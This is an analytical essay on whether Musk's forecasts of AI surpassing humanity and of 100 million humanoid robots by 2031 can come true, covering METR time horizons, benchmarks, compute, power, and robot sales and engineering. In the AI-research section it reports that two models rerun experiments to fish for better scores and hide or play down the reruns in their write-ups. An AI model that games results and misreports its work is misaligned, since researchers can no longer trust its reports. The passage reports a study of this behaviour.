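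In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by voting. Several strong young players helped them, and they made Kasparov work very hard, but he won after 62 moves. Added together, their chess ability would have been thousands of times greater than his. Voting let them use some of what the strongest players knew, but it could not combine the abilities of all 50,000 into those of a single, far stronger player.

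Companies and universities combine people's abilities much better than a vote does, because they let people specialise and they keep records of what people learn. One test of AI against them could give the same job, such as developing a drug or designing a chip, to an organisation run by people and to one made up of AI agents, then compare how long each takes, how much it costs and how good the result is. A quicker test could be a forecasting tournament in which AI competes against the combined forecast of all the human entrants.

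AI organisations would have the same problem of combining abilities. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of one model are each right 60% of the time but all make the same mistakes, their vote is also right only 60% of the time. Companies could reduce this problem by using different models or giving the copies different information. Copies can also exchange everything they have written down almost instantly, which gives them an advantage over people.

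An organisation of AI agents could beat human organisations before AI can beat the best person at every task, just as a good company can beat a brilliant inventor without employing anyone as brilliant. It might also need far less processing power than all human brains combined. But AI could do most of the world's intellectual work and still run organisations badly, if the agents duplicated each other's work or nobody trusted them to sign contracts.

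No test could compare AI with humanity working as one team, because humanity has never worked that way. Armies, rival companies and opposing lawyers use much of their intelligence to defeat each other. An AI would instead have to outperform the best organisations people have built, which is a testable standard but a lower one than Musk's phrase suggests.

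## Whether AI is improving fast enough

In January Musk said AI was improving tenfold a year, but he didn't say what he was measuring. His figure now matches one published measure, METR's time horizons, which track the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is about tenfold growth a year.

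### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method it used until this autumn. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of a set of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeeded became the length of the task. Each AI then tried every task six times, and METR fitted a curve to its results:

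P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the AI's 50% horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8, which would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A model with a 50% horizon of a week cannot be trusted with a week's work, because it would fail about half of the tasks of that length.

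METR's tasks are also easier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and a computer can score them, while real work often depends on other people and on knowing what happened last year. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks.

Estimates of long horizons were especially uncertain because METR had few long tasks. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, so the estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is better than the old tasks could have given, though not strictly comparable with earlier estimates.

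METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the older data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size matters little for a forecast, because at the present rate horizons would grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

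But task length and ability can grow at different rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This makes Musk's figure hard to interpret even if it is correct.

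### Carrying the trend to 2031

Musk's deadline of May 2031 is 54 months after METR's update. If the horizon was one 40-hour working week at the time of the update and doubles every d months, it will be 40 × 2^(54/d) hours at the deadline. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Basis | 50% horizon in May 2031 | When it reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | The latest trend | About 650 working years | Mid-2028 |
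| 7 months | The average from 2019 to 2025 | About 4 working years | Early 2030 |
| 12 months | A slowdown, for comparison | About 5 months | Mid-2032 |

The range is wide because small differences in doubling time compound. Cotra describes the rate from 2019 to 2025 as slightly less than two doublings a year. The table's top row holds only if a much faster recent trend lasts another four and a half years.

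Even the time horizon in that row would not show that AI had passed humanity. A medium-sized engineering company of 130 people does 650 working years of work in five years. The figure would apply only to software and similar work, and the AI would have an even chance of failing. No one could check the figure, because METR would first have to find people to do the same tasks. However, companies could run many copies of such an AI, so the copies together could exceed the total of human work even if the AI's horizon were far below that total.

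There is also some evidence that horizons on real work are much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with horizons estimated from their models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if that gap stayed the same, real work would lag the benchmark trend by only about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. That evidence covers only four months at one company, and converting benchmark scores into horizons adds another source of error. Still, this is the most direct challenge to the table's top row, because it concerns the kind of work that would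 have to speed up.

### The Riemann hypothesis and 3-SAT

In the autumn of 2026, AI settled two questions that had defeated specialists for decades. The more famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and a 76,000-line version followed within the week. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), along with a proof of the more general hypothesis for a family of related functions.

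Levent Alpöge has said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Alpöge guided the approach at first, so the result is not evidence that AI can choose and finish such a project alone.

A result from October comes closer to that. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. With n variables, trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was that even the best method would need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists had relied on it, or on a stronger version, to argue that many other problems were hard.

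On 26 October, OpenAI released a machine-checked proof by its AI that refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The exponent in the new method's running time grows more slowly than n, the number of variables, but that does not make the method fast enough to be practical. The bigger question about such problems, whether P equals NP, remains open.

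These results are strong evidence that AI is improving quickly, because nobody could have trained a model on the answers. On these questions AI has done what no mathematician or computer scientist had managed to do, which is a narrow version of what Musk predicts. But a computer could reject wrong answers to both problems, which it can't do for most intellectual work.

### Exam questions and paid work

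Scores on difficult exams have risen almost as dramatically. Long Phan and colleagues introduced a set of expert-level questions across many disciplines in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. They meant the exam to stay hard for years, and the best model at the time scored 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. The later model could use tools, so the two scores are not quite comparable, but tools alone could hardly account for a ninefold rise. Another 22 months at this rate would take the score past the maximum of 100%, so the exam will soon be unable to show progress, however fast AI improves.

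AI has improved just as fast at games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

AI is further behind on paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on entire freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as the next model tested. If the odds of success kept growing at that rate, AI would complete 90% of the projects by about the end of 2027. Two dates are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that a low score in 2026 is weak evidence about 2031.

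In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 kinds of task that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and they still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. A person may have to redo the difficult third of a report that earns two-thirds of the marks, so AI can save much less work than the score suggests.

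### AI as an AI researcher

AI's ability to do its own research matters more than its score on any exam, because many forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development. Two experiments in 2026 gave AI research questions whose answers it could not have read. In both, it did the research badly, although it handled the technical work well.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. Claude had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on running itself and its assistants, and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded Claude's papers on the conference's six-point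 scale and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1.

Claude had read the literature, fixed broken servers and run hundreds of experiments without human help. It had also thought of ideas much like the authors' own, but it abandoned its best ones after small, weak tests. It had planned about 42 hours of exploration on the personality question but settled on a method after five. In its own reviews, it judged that the papers were not good enough, but it added caveats instead of changing direction. It finished with more than half its budget unused.

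The design has weaknesses. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and might have preferred their own approach. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them.

Epoch AI avoided the problem of biased graders by using a numerical target. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique, with 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. Sol's technique seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and part of its score came from repeated runs. After correcting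 for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable's technique brought no real improvement.

Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or played down the reruns. Fable's working notes described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps because their agents had no single number to improve. If researchers have to check everything an AI reports, they lose much of the time it saves them.

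Newer models that probably remembered the human method from their training did better in Epoch's test but still could not match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. METR also found weak judgement in its November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

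These failures seem to conflict with METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and says METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Both can be true if people choose what to investigate and AI does most of the work that follows. AI can then make a researcher with good ideas much faster, even if it would waste a week working alone. But the fastest forecasts need AI to choose well too, and in mid-2026 it could not. The models in both experiments are one or two generations old, and nobody has published a repeat of either with the newest ones.

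### How a high ceiling can hide a low floor

An AI that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis can still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions to find out how common such mistakes are. The questions come in 136 families of four, which vary details such as the names or the arrangement of objects. The exam includes only questions that at least one leading model had answered wrongly by July, so it overstates how often AI fails in everyday use.

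The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure. The weakest model scored 18.6%, although it could answer at least one question in almost every family.

Arithmetic explains part of the gap. If an AI has a chance p of success on each try and its tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, while the chance that all of them succeed is p^k. With p at 90% and k at 16, the AI is practically certain to succeed at least once but has only a 19% chance of succeeding every time. The same AI can therefore look brilliant on a job that needs only one success and unreliable on a job where every try must succeed.

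One correct proof is enough to solve a mathematical problem. An AI with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof has a better than 99% chance of finding it in 5,000 independent tries, and a program such as Lean can reject the failed attempts. By contrast, running a company's accounts requires consistent accuracy, because one wrong payment can matter more than a thousand correct ones.

In practice, however, a model's mistakes are not independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries, so if its errors were independent, it would have had a 70% chance of answering a question correctly 16 times in a row. It did so 92.4% of the time, because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest almost always right. Asking again does not fix errors that repeat like this. Checking one company's model with another's would not always help either, since 15 of the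 18 models failed the same question.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, mainly by miscounting objects or misjudging positions. When the researchers had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon think less, its score for full consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3 on vision questions. More reasoning doesn't help much if the model starts from a wrong count. These errors matter more for robots than for software, although software used for office work also has to read many charts and screenshots.

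People are not perfectly reliable either. Volunteers working without calculators or other aids got 90.8% of the exam's original questions right, which is lower than the best models scored on a single try. Nobody tested whether people could give 16 correct answers in a row. They would do so about 21% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but the real figure is probably higher because some people are more careful than others. The exam therefore shows that AI still makes mistakes on easy tasks, but it doesn't show that people do better.

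For Musk's forecast, AI's best results matter most in discovery, while reliability matters more in all other work. AI could find better algorithms or new drugs while failing most of the time, as long as a test picked out the successes. But if AI did more intellectual work than all of humanity, there would not be enough people to check it. Computers would have to do the checking, or the AI would have to be reliable without it. Reliability is therefore the harder requirement, at least where no automatic test exists.

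Models are quickly becoming more consistent, though. GPT-6 Astra failed to be fully consistent 17% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra 8%. The rate for Anthropic's Fable fell from 50% in version 5.1 to 26% in version 5.2. If new versions keep halving the failures, four more would take GPT's rate to about 0.5%, and developers would have until 2031 to produce them.

### Electricity, chips and money

None of these trends can continue if companies run out of what they need to build data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, which implies a 98-fold increase over five years. Power supply is unlikely to keep pace. The projected twelvefold rise by 2031 would raise AI's power use from the 20–25 gigawatts Patel estimated in February to roughly 240–300, or about half the average electricity use of the United States today.

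Better chips would make up much of the difference. If computing per watt rose by 40% a year, twelve times the power would run about 65 times the computing. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, reaching 65 times instead of 98 amounts to a delay of about five months. Such a shortage would slow AI but not stop it, even if data centres in orbit never worked. METR concluded that growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that a year of scarce power would not immediately reverse it.

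The power supply could fall well short of that projection if Musk is right that available power outside China is growing by only 10% to 20% a year. AI's power use can grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it, but AI would then compete with households and other businesses, which could lead voters to oppose its expansion.

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists opponents' complaints about utility bills, water use and air pollution. A company refused by one town can usually go to another, as xAI did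 when it put a power plant across the state line in Mississippi, so these votes mostly cause delays. Similar restrictions by whole states or the federal government would matter far more.

Chip supply is slower to expand. If a new factory takes five years to get going, as Musk says, most of the chips made before May 2031 will have to come from factories that already exist or are under construction. Their owners can still increase output by giving AI more of their capacity or adopting better designs, but they cannot quickly build more factories to meet a surge in demand.

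Money may be the least predictable limit. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a company that buys 2.5 times as much computing each year must spend 1.75 times as much each year. If it spent $100 billion in 2026, it would spend about $1.6 trillion in 2031. For now, investors are willing to pay. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public in what Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster" offering, and Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes part of that growth to investment in AI.

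Anthropic and OpenAI together earn only about $105 billion a year. Spending in the trillions would require either much larger revenues or investors prepared to wait years for them. If AI starts to do a large share of paid work, the revenues could follow. If it keeps scoring only two-thirds of the marks, investors may lose patience before 2031, and growth in computing power would slow when the forecast most depends on it.

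### Whether people underestimate the pace

Past forecasts are a better test of whether AI is improving fast enough than anyone's impression of its speed. On 14 January, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time) would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra was near the top of her range, as measured on METR's new set of tasks.

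*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. It expected the best model to fix 85% of the software problems in a test called SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. A comment in tdo's thread that month put the actual figure at 75%. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario's fastest curve gave AI an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but METR's best measurement the following spring was 3.1 hours.

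| Forecast | Made by | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 | About 40 hours in November, on new tasks | Too slow |
| 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | LEAP's median expert, spring 2026 | 3.1 hours before the survey closed | Probably too slow |
| 85% on SWE-bench by August 2025 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 75% | Too fast |
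| 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025 | *AI 2027*'s fastest curve | 3.1 hours in spring 2026 | Too fast |
| AI research agents get stuck in errors they cannot fix | 9 of 11 of Kirgis's colleagues, 2026 | Agents fixed all but one | Too pessimistic |
| 30% chance that an agent's paper earns at least a weak acceptance | Median of Kirgis's colleagues, 2026 | Authors rejected both | Consistent with the forecast |

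Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would get better at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results. They have done better at predicting its failures of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 of their collaborators before running the experiments. Nearly all expected technical breakdowns that mostly did not happen, but 10 correctly predicted that the AI agents would take shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid.

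Musk's claim was about most people, however, and these forecasters all follow AI for a living or as a serious hobby. If its progress in mathematics surprised even them, it very probably surprised the public too. That supports his view of the past year's progress but does not show whether forecasters are still too cautious. Many have since moved their dates earlier, and a forecast that accounts for the surprises of 2026 is as likely to be too early as too late.

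## One hundred million humanoid robots by 2031

Companies have built about 60,000 to 110,000 humanoid robots so far, depending on which machines one counts. Musk predicts that at least 100 million will exist by 2031, which would require the number to grow about a thousandfold in less than five years.

### Counting humanoids

The consultancy Frost & Sullivan has the broadest figures, estimating that companies sold 35,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and 36,000 in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports. The 2026 figure includes small robots, robots on wheels and robots limited to pre-programmed movements. Frost & Sullivan separately counted 6,000 full-size humanoids with AI of their own. UBTECH, a Shenzhen company, sold 1,079 such robots in 2025. Its count includes only machines taller than 160 centimetres that are neither toys nor remote-controlled, according to the Shenzhen Development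 and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026).

Other firms report lower counts. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a second worldwide count, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two more, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives one from the research firm IDC. Fortune (2026) gives an estimate for 2025 from Omdia, another research firm.

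| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost & Sullivan | 35,000 | 36,000 | EconoTimes |
| Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | Not given | Over 30,000 | ChinaTechNews |
| IDC | Not given | Nearly 25,000 | Koetsier |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 | Counterpoint Research |
| Smart Analytics Global | Not given | 19,100 | ChinaTechNews |
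| Omdia | Over 13,000 | Not given | Fortune |
| Frost & Sullivan, full-size with AI | Not given | 6,000 | EconoTimes |

The latest figures are from 4 December, when Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reported that Counterpoint had counted more than 16,000 humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter and more than 38,000 so far in 2026.

Musk is forecasting how many robots will exist, and adding up sales overstates that number because owners scrap some of them. If his forecast came true, the difference would be small in 2031, because sales would be growing so fast that most of the robots would be less than a year old. The difference would be much larger if robots wore out within weeks.

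### How fast sales would have to grow

Suppose companies sell 80,000 humanoids in 2026, which is roughly where Frost & Sullivan's half-year figure would lead, and sales then multiply by g every year. The total sold by the end of 2030 is

80,000 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴)

For this to reach 100 million, g has to be about 5.7. Including all of 2031 adds a g⁵ term and lowers the required g to about 3.9. Musk's five years end in May 2031, so his forecast requires a g between these values.

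If sales grew 3.9-fold each year, companies would sell about 310,000 humanoids in 2027, 1.2 million in 2028, 5 million in 2029, 19 million in 2030 and 75 million in 2031. The world's vehicle makers took more than a century to reach their current output of about 90 million cars, vans and lorries a year. Raw materials would not be the main difficulty, since 75 million robots of 60 kilograms each would weigh about as much as three million cars. But buyers would also have to spend $2 trillion on those robots at a price of about $27,000 each. That price is based on Smart Analytics Global's forecast that the industry will earn about $1.6 billion from about 60,000 robots in 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*.

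Starting from a lower sales figure raises the required growth rate less than one might expect. If only full-size robots with AI count, and companies sell 15,000 of them in 2026, sales have to grow 5.6-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold.

On some counts the industry has just managed the slower of these rates. Counterpoint found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier. But growth already seems to be slowing. Counterpoint expects just over 50,000 shipments in all of 2026, about 3.1 times the 2025 total. Shipments rose from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter, which would be about 2.7-fold growth if it continued for a year. On Frost & Sullivan's broader count, even 80,000 sales in 2026 would be only 2.3 times those of 2025.

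Percentage growth can also be very high when sales start from a small number. UBTECH reported that its sales of full-size humanoids rose by 35,866% in 2025, but it had sold only three in 2024.

Cars, smartphones and industrial robots all spread more slowly than Musk's forecast requires. American factories sold about 4,200 cars in 1900 and 181,000 in 1910, or 46% more each year. Smartphone sales rose by about 55% a year between 2009 and 2013, when they passed a billion. Yearly installations of industrial robots, the arms that weld and lift in factories, grew by about 9% a year in the decade to 2024 and reached 542,000. Tesla's cars may be the fairest comparison, because they also started small and Musk was in charge. Deliveries rose from about 22,000 in 2013 to 1.8 million in 2023, or 55% a year.

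| Yearly growth in sales after 2026 | Where the rate comes from | Sales in 2031 | Total sold, 2026 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9-fold | Needed for 100 million by the end of 2031 | 75 million | 100 million |
| 3.1-fold | Counterpoint's forecast for 2026 | 23 million | 34 million |
| 2.7-fold | The rise from the first half of 2026 to the third quarter | 11 million | 18 million |
| 1.95-fold | IDC's forecast for 2025 to 2030 | 2.3 million | 4.5 million |
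| 1.55-fold | Tesla's cars, 2013 to 2023 | 0.7 million | 1.9 million |

Every row starts from 80,000 sales in 2026. Lowering the growth rate from 3.9-fold to 2.7-fold cuts the total number of robots by four-fifths.

### Tesla's targets and output

Longport reported that Tesla planned to build 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, but Musk apparently gave up the 2025 target, mainly because of problems with the hand. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), Counterpoint credited Tesla with nearly 5% of the 16,000 humanoids installed in 2025, or just under 800. Omdia's estimate is a few hundred at most.

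Production in 2026 is well above that but well below the target. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. If Tesla averaged 400 a week from August to December, it would make about 9,000 in the year. Managers reportedly aimed for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and a steady climb to that rate would bring the total to about 15,000, less than a third of 50,000.

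Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X in Fremont, California, in early May and gave their space to Optimus, its humanoid robot. On 21 October Musk told investors that "early production" had begun there and that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line able to make a million robots a year (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). He expected the line to take at least a year to reach its full speed of about 20,000 robots a week because engineers were still changing parts of the design.

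Tesla's written statements are more guarded than Musk's. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) notes that Tesla called the Fremont operation an "Early Ramp" in its third-quarter update and set no production target. In its quarterly filing, Tesla wrote only that it was taking steps towards large-scale production of Optimus. It listed staffing, the supply of components and new production methods as risks to its manufacturing plans in general.

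Musk's dates for selling the robot have slipped. In January he expected to sell humanoids to the public by the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported that by October he expected only the first deliveries to other companies around then, for industrial work that is dangerous, repetitive or runs around the clock. In December he put large-scale production at around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026).

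If Tesla kept to that schedule and ran the Fremont line at full capacity throughout 2028, it would make a million robots, most of the 1.2 million that the slower growth path requires that year. Tesla also plans a factory in Austin, Texas, for the next version of Optimus, with a target of 10 million a year, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Even at full capacity, the two factories would supply less than 15% of the 75 million robots needed in 2031, and making the rest would take about 65 more lines like the one in Fremont.

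### Who buys Chinese humanoids, and for what

China makes nearly all the humanoids on the market. In the first half of 2026, Shanghai-based AgiBot shipped 9,700 and Unitree shipped more than 7,000, together about three-quarters of Counterpoint's world total. Unitree listed its shares in Shanghai on 19 August, becoming the first humanoid maker on China's domestic stock market, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported. UBTECH has raised its 2026 forecast for its Walker S series of industrial robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

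AgiBot shows how fast a company can expand, and perhaps how soon its growth levels off. It took more than two years to reach 5,000 robots and then six months to get from 5,000 to 15,000, a supply chain executive said in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The executive credited new suppliers experienced in large-scale manufacturing, many of them from the car industry. By September AgiBot had made 20,000, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The last 5,000 took roughly a quarter, about the same pace as in the first half of the year. Output could accelerate again when the company brings out new models, but its growth that quarter was far slower than quadrupling every year would require.

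Most buyers do not want these robots for ordinary work. Counterpoint found that over 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19% went to guiding and serving customers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Smart Analytics Global classed more than 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial. The two firms may be describing much the same robots, since a company that rents out dancing robots for events is a commercial customer. Counterpoint attributed most of the third-quarter growth to robots serving people in parks, shops and other public places.

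Demand of this kind is limited, because a theme park needs only a few robots and many students in a laboratory can share one. A market of 75 million a year requires robots that do enough useful work to pay for themselves. PwC's *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026) describes Chinese suppliers and customers as holding each other back. Customers wait for better robots, while makers need more robots at work to collect the data that would improve them.

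### Hands, touch and training data

According to AllMind's transcript of Tesla's second-quarter call, Musk promised that Optimus would have "human and then superhuman dexterity". Three months later he agreed with one of his engineers that the hand was still the main problem. The fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and unlike human skin they do not heal. The engineer also worried about the reliability of Tesla's custom gears. The Information's report described fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that could not maintain quality at high volume.

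Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks there is a more basic problem than materials. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that AI learned to handle speech and images so well because engineers had already spent decades working out how to record and compress them. Nobody has done this for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a robot that learns from videos of people gets no data on what those receptors detected. He therefore expects companies to spend a great deal of money without producing robots as dexterous as people.

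The best results of 2026 are encouraging, but most do not test Brooks's claim. Counterpoint describes a new generation of control software that combines two kinds of model. One turns camera images and instructions into movements, and the other predicts what will happen next, which helps the robot with tasks it has few or no examples of. AgiBot's G2 robots work in groups on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Galbot, a Beijing company, announced a successful test of its robots on battery maker CATL's production lines. The tasks nearest to wide use are carrying, sorting and inspecting, and a robot can do much of this work with a simple gripper.

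A better argument against Brooks comes from surgery. For years surgeons operated through robotic instruments that gave them almost no sense of touch, and they learned to judge by sight how hard they were pulling on a thread. Good judgement can evidently make up for a lot of missing sensation. But those surgeons had spent their whole lives handling things, and a robot would have to get that experience some other way.

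Tesla wants its robots to learn through practice in its "Optimus Academy", for which it now plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them. If 15,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day, they would accumulate about 110 million hours in a year, far more than any person could in a lifetime. That might be enough practice, and it is the best reason to think robots could improve suddenly. But the academy would use roughly the first year's output of robots, and their hands would have to withstand the wear. So far, the Optimus robots working in Tesla's factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas, and most of the others are used for testing and data collection.

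Brooks also expects that many future machines sold as humanoids will have wheels and grippers instead of legs and fingers. Frost & Sullivan already counts wheeled robots as humanoids. Brooks could therefore be right about dexterity even if sales grow quickly, and machines that look much less human than Optimus could make up part of Musk's 100 million.

### Wear, batteries and magnets

Musk told investors that Tesla still has to make sure Optimus does not wear out after a month of use. If robots lasted only a month, a factory making a million a year would keep only about 80,000 in service at any time, roughly one month's production. The version Tesla intends to sell will have to meet stricter durability standards than the robots it is building now. Engineers can speed up some wear tests by running parts faster or under heavier loads, but the surest way to test whether a hand lasts a year takes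 a full year, and Tesla has time for only a few such rounds before 2031.

Batteries limit what a robot can do more than how many robots companies can build. Most humanoids run for only a few hours on a charge, so a robot on a night shift needs spare batteries or frequent breaks to recharge. UBTECH's Walker S2 can swap its own battery, which largely solves the problem in a factory. The early Optimus design had a 2.3 kilowatt-hour pack, and 75 million of those packs would need about as many battery cells as three million electric cars.

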